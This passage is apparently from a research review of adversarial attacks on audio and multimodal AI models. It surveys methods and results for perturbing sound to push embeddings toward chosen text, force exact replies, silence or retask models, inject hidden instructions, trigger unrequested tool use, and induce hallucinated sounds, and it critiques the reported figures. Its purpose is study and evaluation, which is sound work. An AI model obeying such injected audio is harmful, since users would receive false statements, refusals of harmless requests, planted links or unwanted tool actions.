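When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attacked both encoders at 0.01 without knowing the exact wording of the target, AudioCLIP was harder to attack in three of four tests. If waveform samples always gave the attacker an advantage, AudioCLIP should have been easier to attack here too. But these tests also depend on how far apart each model's text encoder places different wordings, so they don't isolate the effect of the input.

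### How much the number of inputs matters

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's explanation of attacks on images, that many tiny changes add up, implies that larger inputs are easier to attack. A linear encoder gives an idea of how much easier. Suppose it computes one number of the embedding as a weighted sum of the input values:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The attacker raises each value by ε if its weight is positive and lowers it by ε if its weight is negative. Every term then increases, and the output rises by

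ε × ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ| )

The sum in brackets is 2 for four weights of size 0.5 and 4 for 16 weights of size 0.25. The squares of the weights add up to 1 in both cases, so both encoders respond equally strongly to random noise, but the attacker can move the second encoder's output twice as far. In general, n weights of size 1/√n add up to √n.

A colour image has 150,528 values. A two-second clip has 25,600 cells by Girdhar and colleagues' description and 26,112 in ImageBind's code. The overlapping squares don't quite fill either grid. They cover 126 of the 128 bands and 196 columns, so unless the program pads the edges, only 24,696 cells can affect the embedding. The predicted advantage of photographs is then

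√( 150,528 / 24,696 ) ≈ 2.5

or 2.4 if all 26,112 cells count. Using three clips per recording doesn't change this. ImageBind's code averages their embeddings, so the attacker has three times as many cells, each with a third of the influence.

The next table compares the prediction with Zhang and colleagues' results on ImageBind. The last column shows how much the attack raised the average similarity to the target text at the smallest budget, 1/255 for images and 0.005 for sounds.

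| Input | Adjustable values | Square root | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 150,528 | 388 | 0.485 |
| Thermal images | 50,176 | 224 | 0.015 |
| AudioSet clips | 24,696 | 157 | 0.098 |
| AudioCaps clips | 24,696 | 157 | 0.102 |

Photographs gained about five times as much as sounds, twice what input size alone predicts. But the photographs also had a larger budget, because ImageBind divides pixel values by about 0.27, which turns a change of 1/255 into 0.0145, nearly three times the sound budget. Input size and budget together predict a ratio of about seven, assuming the weights of both encoders have the same overall length. If the sound encoder's weights were twice as long, the predicted ratio would halve. The linear model is therefore consistent with the gap between photographs and sounds, but it is too flexible to explain it.

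Input size does not easily explain the results for thermal images. Photographs have three times as many values as thermal images, so they should move √3 (about 1.7) times as far, but they gained more than 30 times as much. Even if the program rescaled only the colour pixels, the predicted ratio would be only about six. A thermal image also has twice as many values as a sound clip, yet it moved much less. The final similarities at the largest budget follow the order of input sizes only if all three clips are counted in full.

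Real encoders aren't linear, even for small changes. Doubling the sound budget from 0.005 to 0.01 roughly tripled the gain, to 0.27 on AudioSet and 0.31 on AudioCaps, whereas a linear encoder would have doubled it.

The comparison with AudioCLIP is even less certain, because its inputs are in different units. A ten-second clip has 160,000 samples at ImageBind's rate and 441,000 at the rate used for CDs. If AudioCLIP takes in the whole clip, an attacker can change at least as many values as in a photograph. This could explain why AudioCLIP's sounds and photographs are about equally easy to attack at the smallest budgets, but so could several other things.

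### The link to text and the type of network

How the model learned to link each type of input to text best fits the pattern of results at small budgets. At the smallest budget, at least 90% of attacks succeeded where training matched the input directly with text, as it did for photographs on both models and for sounds on AudioCLIP. At most 39% succeeded for sounds and thermal images on ImageBind, where the link to text emerged without direct matching.

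A plausible explanation is that training on pairs of sounds and texts teaches the encoder to turn small differences in sound into the differences that separate one text from another. ImageBind's sound encoder learned only the differences that separate pictures. Some of these also separate texts, but a small perturbation may have little effect on the other differences between texts. A larger one can evidently overcome this, since ImageBind's sounds come very close to their target texts at budgets of 0.05 and above.

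LanguageBind is a partial test because, like ImageBind, it uses a transformer on spectrograms, but it links sound directly to text. Lu's attack still cut its accuracy on everyday sounds to 19%, so using a transformer on spectrograms evidently isn't enough to protect a model. But the attack was untargeted, so it doesn't show whether LanguageBind is more vulnerable than ImageBind.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues provide another indirect test. They perturbed images using only texts and other images as targets, then searched for the images with sounds of the target, such as a dog barking. Their proxy attack put the perturbed image first in 40% of searches on LanguageBind, 20% on One-PEACE and 9% on ImageBind. LanguageBind's lead would be expected if a direct link places sounds closer to the texts that describe them. However, the direct attack, which aims at a single text, reached only 5% on LanguageBind,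 against 9% on ImageBind. The proxy attack's lead was also smaller when sounds served as class labels, at 17% against 11%.

The type of network seems to matter less. At 1/255, attacks on photographs succeeded about equally often on ImageBind's transformer and AudioCLIP's convolutional network. ImageBind's sound encoder is also a transformer, though much smaller than its image encoder, and most attacks on it failed at the smallest budget. Architecture affects whether a perturbation made on one model works on another, but that is a separate matter from how easily an attacker can fool a model whose weights are known.

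The models also differ in how widely they scatter text embeddings, which affects how precise an attack has to be. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that One-PEACE's embeddings are more scattered than those of ImageBind and LanguageBind. In MS-COCO searches whose wording the attacker didn't know, their proxy attack on images succeeded 31% of the time on One-PEACE, compared with 71% on ImageBind and 87% on LanguageBind. AudioCLIP's low rates in their audio tests could have a similar cause, but they don't report how scattered its embeddings are.

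### Why AudioCLIP's similarities level off

AudioCLIP is easier to fool than ImageBind at small perturbation budgets, but its perturbed sounds never come very close to their targets. Their average similarity to the targets reaches only 0.41 for labels and 0.49 for captions, while ImageBind's exceeds 0.9 for both. AudioCLIP's direct link between sounds and texts can't explain this, since it should bring the two closer together.

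Contrastive training, like classification, depends only on relative similarities. Girdhar and colleagues used a temperature of 0.05 for sound, so a lead of 0.1 gives the target about 7.4 times a competitor's weight (exp(0.1/0.05)), whether the two similarities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Two models can therefore rank texts equally well while using very different ranges of similarity. Unaltered photographs have an average similarity of 0.14 to their own labels on AudioCLIP, half the figure on ImageBind. In Zhang and colleagues' attack on AudioCLIP's outputs, an average similarity of 0.17 was enough to give every photograph its target label.

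This explains why 0.41 is enough, but not why the similarity stops there. One possibility is that all of AudioCLIP's sound embeddings share a large component that no text has. Write a sound embedding of length 1 as

e = g·u + √(1 − g²)·v

where u is the shared direction, at right angles to every text, and v is the part that varies between sounds, both of length 1. The similarity to a text t is then

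cos(e, t) = √(1 − g²) · cos(v, t)

Even if the attacker makes v identical to the target text, the score can't exceed √(1 − g²). A ceiling of 0.41 corresponds to g = 0.91. The shared component lowers every text's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. If v has a similarity of 1.0 to "rain" and 0.6 to "a siren", the final scores are 0.41 and 0.25.

The limit would have to be in the sound encoder, because photographs reach 0.81 on the same model. Networks like ESResNeXt usually end by averaging activations that can't be negative, which could give all clips a large common component. If so, two unrelated clips would have a similarity of about g², or 0.83, which is easy to test. Dou and colleagues' AudioCLIP table gives a similarity of only 0.19 between unaltered clips and their generated sound. That would rule out a large common component, but the figures probably didn't come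 from AudioCLIP.

The search may also have stalled. AudioCLIP's learned transform could give PGD gradients that lead to a poor solution, which a larger budget would not help it escape. Starting the attack from many random points, as Mądry and colleagues did with images, would help distinguish a stalled search from a true ceiling. If every run ended near 0.41, a ceiling would be more likely. An attacker could also drop the budget and optimise a sound from scratch to see how close any input can come to a text.

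### An experiment to separate the causes

Zhang and colleagues, Dou and colleagues, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) all compared complete encoders, so the possible causes varied together. A researcher could test three of these causes on existing models.

To test the effect of the input, a researcher could attack both models through the waveform, with budgets from about 0.0001 upwards, and find the signal-to-noise ratio at which half the attempts on each model succeed. If that ratio were about the same for ImageBind and AudioCLIP, most of the gap at 0.005 would come from the units in which the budget is measured.

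To test the effect of input size, one could let the attacker change only 24,696 randomly chosen values in each photograph. The linear model predicts that this would cut the attack's effect by a factor of six, because there would be a sixth as many weights, each the same size as before. This is a harsher test than comparing two encoders whose weights have the same norm. If the attack still succeeded about 93% of the time at 1/255, the number of values could hardly explain why audio is harder to attack.

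A researcher could test the link to text in a similar way using ImageBind alone. ImageBind's training matched sounds directly with pictures, so the researcher could aim the same clips at photographs instead of texts, using lists of equal length with similarly spaced answers. If attacks with a budget of 0.005 usually reached a chosen photograph but not a chosen text, the likely reason would be that the link between sound and text is emergent.

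Testing the effect of the encoder's architecture requires training new models. A researcher could train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same AudioSet spectrograms, each once paired with video frames and once with class names, and keep the same frozen image and text encoders throughout. Attacking the four resulting models would show the separate effects of architecture and pairing, and whether the effect of one depends on the other. Each model would need several training runs, since random starting weights could also affect its resistance to attack. Using 400 clips per test instead of 100 would reduce the margin of error for a success rate near 50% from about ten percentage points to about five.

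## Steering the captions and replies of audio-language models

An attack on a shared embedding space moves one vector towards a target but does not directly control what a program does with that vector. If the program is a language model and the attacker has its weights, the attacker can target the reply more directly by computing how each sample in the clip affects the probability of each word, then adjusting the clip until the chosen words are the most likely. How well this works depends partly on how the model takes in sound.

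### How sound reaches the language model

A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector. Developers make it accept sound by converting an audio clip into vectors of the same kind and placing them beside those of the user's question. PandaGPT gets only one vector per clip, from ImageBind, while most newer audio-language models get a long sequence. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, takes its sound encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, give the encoder's output as 750 vectors of 1,280 numbers each, or 960,000 numbers in total, compared with 1,024 in an ImageBind embedding. The sequence also keeps the order of events, so it can represent a spoken sentence word by word.

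These vectors are continuous features, which means that a small change in the sound changes them slightly. Nine of the 13 models that Chen and colleagues attacked work this way. Three others (SpeechGPT, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio) use discrete tokens. Their encoders also compute a feature vector e for each short stretch of sound, but then replace it with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook:

token = the k that minimises ‖e − cₖ‖

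where cₖ is entry number k. The language model receives only that number and looks up its own vector for it, as it does for a word. The last of the 13, Kimi-Audio, is a hybrid that combines tokens with continuous features.

The rounding makes the attack harder. Suppose a codebook has entries at 0.2 and 1.0, and the feature is 0.5, so the encoder picks the entry at 0.2. Raising the feature to 0.55 leaves the token unchanged, but raising it past 0.6 switches the token to the entry at 1.0. The gradient is zero between such jumps, so PGD can't use it to find a direction that helps the attack.

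### Raising the probability of chosen words

If q is the user's question and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the reply the attacker wants, the attacker minimises

L(δ) = − Σ log p( tᵢ | x + δ, q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁ )

Each term measures how improbable the next target token is under the model, given the sound, the question and the target's earlier tokens. The attacker supplies those earlier tokens even if the model would not yet produce them, so one wrong word doesn't spoil the gradient for the rest of the target.

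To force a long reply, an attack must make every target token very likely, because the token probabilities multiply. A model that gives each of 20 target tokens a probability of 0.9 produces the whole reply only 12% of the time, compared with 82% at a probability of 0.99. The first few tokens are probably the hardest to force, since a language model tends to continue a sentence fluently once it has begun.

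Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, used this objective on both images and sounds. They attacked LLaVA, which accepts images, and PandaGPT, which accepts both. Two simpler methods had failed: writing the instruction on the image or speaking it in the clip, which neither model obeyed, and matching the input's embedding to that of an instruction.

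The second failure is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results on ImageBind, where they brought photographs to a similarity of 0.96 with their target texts, because the two attacks had different targets. Zhang and colleagues aimed at the output of ImageBind's own text encoder, which shares a space with its image encoder. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to match the vectors that the language model uses for its text tokens, which were trained separately. An instruction also has a vector for every token, while ImageBind produces a single vector for the whole input. Even a perfect match would have replaced the content of the picture or recording, leaving the chatbot unable to discuss it.

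When asked to describe a clip perturbed using the output-level objective, PandaGPT replied with a message the attacker had written, so a single vector was enough to trigger a whole message. That vector may not have resembled the embedding of any ordinary sound or text, but the attacker doesn't need to know in advance what it should look like.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used the first reply to influence the rest of the conversation. A chatbot processes the earlier turns again each time it answers, so it may later follow an instruction contained in its first reply. In their examples, the chatbots adopted a particular manner of speaking or kept bringing up a topic, while still answering questions about the picture or recording. However, the user can see the instruction in the first reply, so this version of the attack isn't well hidden.

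These attacks were proofs of concept. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no limit on the size of the perturbation and gave examples instead of success rates. They used the same number of updates for images and sounds on PandaGPT, but without success rates or perturbation limits, the examples can't show which is easier to exploit.

### Noise alone, and noise before the clip

Sadasivan and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio in the easiest setting for an attack, with no carrier clip or question. The input was only two or four seconds of computed noise, with a budget of 0.01 or 0.1 (peaks 40 or 20 dB below full scale). The three targets were a wake phrase alone and the same phrase followed by each of two harmful requests. They sampled ten replies for each of the 12 combinations of duration, budget and target, and all 120 replies matched the target exactly. Only the random choice of words varied between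 repeats, so the results are better counted as 12 attacks than as 120. They still show that very quiet noise can control the reply when there is no other audio or question.

Background speech affects the attack's results. Sadasivan and colleagues also computed a single perturbation for many speech recordings, this time only to push the encoder's output away from its normal value. At 0.01, the transcripts of 2,000 clips differed from the clean ones by 28% of words on average, compared with 21% for random noise of similar size. The two experiments differ in more than the presence of speech, because this attack had a weaker aim and had to work on every clip.

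Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, put the computed sound before the clip instead of on top of it. One of their aims was to silence the model, which only requires making the first token of the reply the one that ends it. In tests on recordings not used to compute the attack, a 0.64-second prefix never silenced Qwen2-Audio, a 1.6-second prefix silenced it for about 96% of recordings, and a 3.2-second prefix did so for practically all of them.

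On Granite-Speech, a model from IBM, the attack's success depended heavily on how the program chose the reply. The 3.2-second prefix silenced 98.5% of recordings when the program took the most likely token at each step, but only 46% when it compared several candidate replies and favoured longer ones.

Ma and colleagues trained a second prefix to change the model's task. When they asked Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, the prefix made it transcribe the speech in English instead. The transcripts had a word error rate of 6.3%, close to the 5.2% for an ordinary request to transcribe. The prefix also overrode a request to translate into Chinese, although they had not used that request in training. With this prefix, the attacker controls what the model does with the clip but not the exact words of its output.

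The effect can also depend on the speaker's gender, even in clips the attacker has never heard. A prefix designed to silence only women's voices silenced 92% of them, along with 15% of men's. One designed to silence only men's voices silenced 71% of them and left most of the women's transcripts intact.

### A perturbation computed from the encoder alone

All the targeted attacks above need gradients from the whole model. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) needed only Qwen2-Audio's sound encoder for the attack in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*. They argue that this is realistic because companies often combine an open encoder such as Whisper with a private language model.

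They first had a speech synthesiser say the target phrase, and ran the recording through the encoder to get a sequence of vectors B₁, B₂ and so on. They then looked for one perturbation that would give many different clips nearly the same sequence. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the vectors of a perturbed clip, the loss is

L(δ) = average over t of [ 1 − cos( Aₜ, Bₜ ) ]

The loss, like CrossFire's, targets a generated sound instead of a text, which avoids the gap that made Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attempt to match embeddings fail. CrossFire matches one vector for the whole clip, while this attack matches the target moment by moment and so preserves the order of the words. An attack can therefore sometimes control a model's text without an output-level objective.

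Ziv and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each of three targets, using recordings of people reading aloud. The budget was 0.02 on the waveform, or 34 dB below full scale. They tested each perturbation on 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections, with these results:

| Target | Telephone-style speech, three accents | Difficult read speech | One-second spoken keywords | Average |
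|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake phrase | 78.1% | 79.4% | 61.0% | 72.8% |
| Order to open a lock | 97.7% | 94.5% | 85.5% | 92.6% |
| Threat to erase data | 92.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise with the same budget never produced a target phrase. Ziv and colleagues suggest that the wake phrase did worst on the keyword clips partly because they last only a second. But the longest target did best on the same clips, so their short length can't be the whole explanation. With only three targets, it's hard to say what makes a phrase easy to impose.

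An attack succeeded in this test if the model's transcription matched the target exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation. For the wake phrase, Ziv and colleagues also accepted common misspellings. The table therefore covers only transcription. It doesn't show whether the model would act on the phrase, or mention it when the user had asked about something else in the recording.

The claim that the distortion is minimal also needs better evidence. It rests on the budget and on spectrograms in which the original and perturbed clips look nearly the same. Ziv and colleagues report no signal-to-noise ratio and no listening test. If the speech has an average (root-mean-square) level of 0.1, noise that stays at its limit gives a ratio of

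20 log₁₀( 0.1 / 0.02 ) ≈ 14 dB

which listeners would very likely notice. Noise that uses only part of the budget would be quieter, but quieter speech would hide it less well.

In a test on one graphics card, the method made 1,000 updates in about two minutes, while an attack through the whole model took seven and a half minutes and twice the memory. At that speed, the 30,000 updates used to make each perturbation take about an hour. Ziv and colleagues don't report how often the slower attack succeeded, so it is unknown whether the faster method gives less control.

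### Blocked gradients, unknown questions and audible noise

In their AudioHijack attack, Chen and colleagues return to the output-level objective and try to remove three obstacles to using it on a real victim.

One is the rounding in models that use discrete tokens. The usual remedy is to pretend, when computing gradients, that rounding leaves the feature unchanged. That doesn't work here because the encoder's features and the language model's vectors have different lengths. Chen and colleagues instead give every codebook entry a weight that falls with its distance from the feature:

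wₖ ∝ exp( ( −‖e − cₖ‖ + gₖ ) / τ )

where gₖ is random noise and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Take the codebook with entries at 0.2 and 1.0 again, with τ = 0.1 and no noise. A feature of 0.5 gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. At 0.55 the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The encoder still picks the same token, but the weights show that the feature is moving towards the other one. The program uses the real token to compute the reply and the weights to compute the gradient.

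The next obstacle is that the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. Chen and colleagues computed each perturbation over 100 different requests, some typed and some spoken, and tested it on 100 others. They also noticed that when an attack failed on a new request, the model was paying more attention to the request than to the clip. Attention here is a set of numbers inside the model that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They therefore added a penalty whenever the clip's average share of attention, W, fell below a chosen level κ:

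penalty = max( 0, κ − W )

In tests on Voxtral-Mini, a small model from Mistral AI, most of the benefit came from fitting the perturbations to a variety of requests. Perturbations fitted to one pair of requests produced the intended behaviour for only 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the behaviour. Fitting them to many requests raised every rate above 77%. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points when the perturbations were fitted to one pair, but only 1 to 14 when they were fitted to many. The test requests came from the same two collections as the training requests, and real users may make more unusual requests.

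The last obstacle is that the victim may listen to the clip. Chen and colleagues make their change resemble the echo of a room. In a room, each moment of sound mixes with weaker copies of what came just before:

yₙ = h₀xₙ + h₁xₙ₋₁ + h₂xₙ₋₂ + …

Here x is the original waveform, y is what a listener hears and the numbers h describe the room. The attacker starts from the echo of a real room and adjusts h separately for each 0.2 seconds of audio. Since the change consists of copies of the carrier clip, it's loud where the clip is loud and fades during pauses, when ordinary additive noise is easiest to hear.

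The table compares this method with two kinds of additive noise, with results averaged over five models. The first three columns give signal-to-noise ratios, and the last gives PESQ, a computed estimate of how people would rate speech quality, from about 1 (bad) to 4.5 (excellent).

| Type of change | Speech | Everyday sounds | Music | PESQ, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with a fixed limit per sample | 9.9 dB | 12.8 dB | 14.7 dB | 1.18 |
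| Noise with a penalty on its total energy | 22.2 dB | 25.3 dB | 27.2 dB | 2.23 |
| Artificial echo | 29.3 dB | 28.6 dB | 30.1 dB | 3.16 |

The echo method is clearly ahead, but the comparison favours it. For the two kinds of noise, Chen and colleagues compared the perturbed clip with the original recording. For the echo, they compared it with a version of the recording that already had a natural echo. The ratio therefore leaves out the effect of adding an echo. That choice makes sense if the victim never hears the original, since echoes are common in recordings. Someone who knew the original might still notice that the clip sounds as if it were recorded in a different room.

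They also state that their experiments involved no human subjects, so the claim that people can't hear the change rests on computed measures. A PESQ of 3.16 suggests fair quality, noticeably below the level at which the audio would be indistinguishable from the original. The low figures for noise with a fixed limit are another reason to doubt that the perturbations of Ziv and colleagues, which use the same type of limit, go unnoticed.

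### The spread behind the 79% to 96%

Chen and colleagues tried to make the models do six things: claim that they can't hear the audio, refuse a harmless request, state something false, pass on a link, adopt a persona, or use a tool such as web search when the user hasn't asked for it. For the first five, they tested ten target sentences on each of the 13 models, with 100 new requests per target, for a total of 13,000 trials. Depending on the behaviour, the target sentence appeared word for word in 89% to 95% of replies on average. Three other language models classified 84% to 94% of replies as showing the intended behaviour.

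The often-quoted average success rates of 79% to 96% cover all six behaviours, but both ends of the range come from tool use, which was tested on only three models. The 96% is for a single web search, and the 79% is for a task that needed two tools in a row. On the two-tool task, success was 95% on Ultravox-v5, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often output a request for the user to confirm the second step. A range of 84% to 94% better summarizes the results for the full set of 13 models.

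The 13,000 trials make the results look more certain than they are, because each target on each model used one 15-second carrier clip. The trials amount to about 130 perturbed clips with 100 requests each. They are strong evidence that a successful clip works with many requests, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed with another clip or sentence.

SpeechGPT was the only model that mostly resisted the attack. The target sentence appeared in only 23% to 57% of its replies, and the judges found the intended behaviour in 15% to 42%. On the other models, the averages were above 90% by both measures. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to SpeechGPT's codebook, which has only 1,000 entries, compared with more than 16,300 for GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio. This is plausible because fewer entries tend to have wider gaps between them, so a small perturbation may not reach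 the next one. But the models differ in many other ways, and nobody has tried the attack on one model with codebooks of different sizes. Since the other two discrete models were about as easy to attack as the continuous ones, tokenization by itself offers little protection.

Longer carrier clips made the attack more reliable. On Voxtral-Mini, the target sentence appeared in at least 71% of replies with a 7.5-second clip and at least 87% with a 10-second clip, for every behaviour tested. In long recordings, the unperturbed audio can weaken the attack. When Chen and colleagues perturbed 15 seconds of a one-minute recording, Gemma-3n replied that it could not hear the audio 97% of the time. In a ten-minute recording the rate fell to 58%, but perturbing 30 seconds instead of 15 raised it to 89%. Computing the perturbation took from about half an hour to under two hours on two graphics cards.

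An attack that controls one sentence may not control the whole reply. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes produced the falsehood and then corrected it. None of the ten target sentences falsely described a scene, such as by reporting rain instead of a barking dog, though one came close by claiming to hear nothing. An attack that can force a sentence about an unrelated subject could probably force a false caption too, perhaps more easily, since a caption fits a request to describe the clip. But a model that clearly detects the barking could mention it in the next sentence, and the measured rates don't show how often that would happen.

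The same clips also worked, less reliably, on commercial voice agents.

### Making a model report absent sounds without hidden noise

An attacker may not need a computed perturbation. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used misleading questions and ordinary speech to get audio-language models to describe sounds that weren't there. They took clips from AudioCaps and two similar collections, and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro come up with sounds that were absent from each clip. Some suited the scene, such as a cow in a recording of the countryside, and others were random.

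The misleading question assumes that the absent sound is present. Gemini 3 Pro correctly said no when asked whether it could hear seagulls in a recording of waves, but it described them when asked how far away they were. In the other version of the attack, a synthetic voice at the start of the clip mentions the absent sound, for example by asking whether that was a car horn. The model then has to describe everything it hears or answer a question that again assumes the sound is there.

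The table gives the share of replies that accepted the absent sound when it fit the scene. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200.

| Model | Asked if the sound is there | Question assumes the sound | Voice added, asked to describe everything | Voice added, question assumes the sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 16% | 89% | 58% | 99% |
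| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 71% | 39% | 80% |
| GPT 4 Audio | 64% | 91% | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 21% | 86% | 48% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28% | 79% | 95% | 97% |
| R1-AQA | 80% | 78% | 10% | 93% |

The headline figures are 95.35% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 79.65% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini figure is the last entry in its row of the results table, which combines the voice and the misleading question. The Audio Flamingo figure doesn't match any in the detailed results, which are 98.66% for random sounds and 99.19% for plausible ones under the same conditions. A few other percentages in the text also differ from the table, so small differences between models mean little.

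The third column matters most for captions, because it covers an attacker who controls the clip but not the question. This attacker succeeds 39% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, about half the headline rate, and between 10% and 96% of the time on the other models. Seth and colleagues don't say how often the models mention the same absent sounds when they describe the unaltered clips, so some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes.

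Misleading questions and computed perturbations seem to shift a model's attention in opposite directions. Seth and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni paid less attention to the audio when a question assumed a sound was present, as if it were relying on the question instead. AudioHijack draws attention to the audio and away from the question. A model trained to rely more on the audio might therefore resist misleading questions better without becoming any safer against computed perturbations.

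These results suggest that attackers have less need for hidden perturbations when they only want to add a false sound to a description. Adding a sentence of synthetic speech requires no gradients or access to the model's weights, and it works on closed models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2023 that spoken instructions had no effect on PandaGPT, but newer models understand speech, which makes them vulnerable to simple spoken suggestions. If a program labels thousands of clips and nobody listens to them, the attacker has little reason to hide the voice.

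A hidden perturbation is still useful when the victim will hear the clip, because a stray voice talking about a car horn would reveal the attack. It is also the better-tested way to make a model output an exact sentence or trigger a tool. Seth and colleagues didn't attempt either of these, or try to make a model omit a sound that is in the clip, as an attacker might want to do with a gunshot in a security recording.

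### Captioning models and the comparison with images

Attacks on dedicated audio captioning models seem to be very rare. The output-level objective should apply to them directly, with a false caption as the target and the loss computed from the captioner's own probabilities. Compared with a chatbot, a captioner trained only on descriptions of sounds might be harder to steer toward an unrelated sentence but easier to steer toward a plausible false caption. Until someone tests this, the best evidence on captions comes from general models asked to describe a clip.

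Research on images is further along. *CaptionFool* (2026), which presents a universal attack on image captioners, describes two earlier attacks. Kwon and colleagues reversed the meaning of captions by changing only part of a picture, and Ji and colleagues removed chosen words from captions. The audio equivalent of removing a word would be making a captioner leave out a siren, and nobody seems to have published that test. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) uses an instruction placed in a picture to extract documents from the collection that a model searches. It treats steering a model through an image as an established technique.

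CrossFire's test on PandaGPT is still the closest thing to a numerical comparison of white-box control over text. It imposed a single word about equally often through photographs and sounds at moderate budgets. AudioHijack achieves much finer control through sound on newer models, but Chen and colleagues didn't run it on images.

Phi-4-Multimodal would allow a direct comparison of audio and image attacks, because it accepts both kinds of input and its weights are public. A researcher could choose 50 target sentences, half of them false captions, and attack both kinds of input with the same requests, the same number of updates and equally noticeable changes. If the success rates still differed, the cause would have to be the model's two encoders or how its training connected them to the language model, since both attacks would use the same language model.

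## Perturbing only the sound in models that also see video

A model that processes a video's frames as well as its sound has a second source of evidence, which might protect it when an attacker can change only the sound. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this on models that answer questions about videos. The attack is untargeted, so it succeeds whenever a right answer becomes wrong. The version published in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing, tests four models and reports success rates of up to 96%. The January version, *SOUNDBREAK*, gives results for each method on VideoLLaMA2, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni.

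The attacker has the model's weights and computes a single ten-second perturbation for all videos, repeating it if the sound track is longer. The attacker doesn't change the frames or the question. The search starts from a recording of ringing bells. In the main tests, it made 300,000 updates, or 150 passes through 2,000 training questions.

### Six ways to spoil an answer

VideoLLaMA2 has separate encoders for sound and pictures, which feed a language model with 28 layers. Hussain and colleagues wrote objectives that disturb different points along this path.

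The earliest point is the output of the sound encoder. If C₁, C₂ and so on are its vectors for the original clip and A₁, A₂ and so on are those for the perturbed clip, the attacker minimises

L(δ) = average over i of cos( Aᵢ, Cᵢ )

Ziv and colleagues used nearly the same formula in reverse, to pull the vectors towards those of a chosen phrase. Here the perturbation only has to push the vectors away from their original positions, in any direction.

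Three objectives act on attention. One reduces the total attention that the language model pays to the video, another increases its attention to the sound, and a third pushes all attention towards random values. A fifth objective acts on the hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next, and makes them as unlike the original ones as possible. The sixth works on the output probabilities and minimises

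L(δ) = log p( correct answer | x + δ, video, question )

It is the only one that uses the correct answer. Hussain and colleagues also ran all six together with equal weights.

### What lies behind the 96%

The table shows the share of VideoLLaMA2's originally correct answers that became wrong under perturbations computed on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. Music-AVQA has questions with short answers about musical performances. AVSD requires descriptions of home videos, and another language model judges the descriptions. The last column is a signal-to-noise ratio that is unaffected by differences in overall volume.

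| What the attack disturbs | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 89% | 13% | 57% | −1.8 dB |
| Attention to video (reduced) | 19% | 8% | 49% | −1.0 dB |
| Attention to sound (increased) | 56% | 10% | 44% | 0.3 dB |
| Attention (randomised) | 17% | 10% | 46% | 0.1 dB |
| Hidden states | 15% | 10% | 42% | 0.6 dB |
| Output probabilities | 10% | 11% | 50% | −11.5 dB |
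| All six together | 96% | 14% | 59% | −6.2 dB |

The 96% is for the combined objective, tested on the dataset for which the perturbation was computed. That perturbation cut accuracy on AVQA from 95.6% to 3.9% but changed only 14% of the right answers on Music-AVQA. Music-AVQA needed its own perturbation, which Hussain and colleagues computed with the encoder objective. It succeeded 89% of the time on Music-AVQA and 2% of the time on AVQA.

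The AVSD figures are harder to interpret, because they barely depend on the objective. Perturbations computed on Music-AVQA changed only about 2% of right answers on AVQA but turned 22% to 31% of the AVSD descriptions from right to wrong. Many descriptions may be borderline cases that the judge would mark differently after any change in the sound.

These perturbations are also very loud. At −6.2 dB, the noise has about four times the energy of the original sound, whereas the loudest noise in the AudioHijack comparison had about a tenth of the energy of the speech. The budgets ran from 0.3 to 1.0, and at 1.0 the perturbation alone can be as loud as the file allows. Hussain and colleagues write that attacks can succeed at low distortion, which they define partly as a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 0 dB, meaning that the noise is no stronger than the original sound. The best result in the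 January tables that meets this condition is 56%, from increasing attention to the sound. They also measured distortion by applying LPIPS, an image-similarity score, to spectrograms, but they ran no listening test.

They conclude that the encoder is the weakest point, but the ranking depends on how long the search runs. The objective based on output probabilities came last on AVQA at 10%, yet with 10,000 questions it rose from 2% after 100,000 updates to 93% after 500,000. Attacking the encoder may simply take fewer updates. The choice of layers also matters. The hidden-state objective succeeded 33% of the time when it acted on the first ten layers and 15% when it acted on all 28.

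Luck could account for some of the differences, since Hussain and colleagues note that success is sensitive to the random starting point. In a separate test of the encoder objective, which ran until it stopped improving, success was 49% at a budget of 0.3, 52% at 0.7 and 74% at 1.0, all well below the 89% in the table. Two of the attention results also conflict with the accuracy figures. Accuracy on AVQA was still 92% when the attack reduced attention to video and 91% when it randomised attention. Only 4.4% of the answers were wrong before the attacks, so neither attack can have changed more than about 9% of the right answers to wrong ones if both sets of figures cover the same questions.

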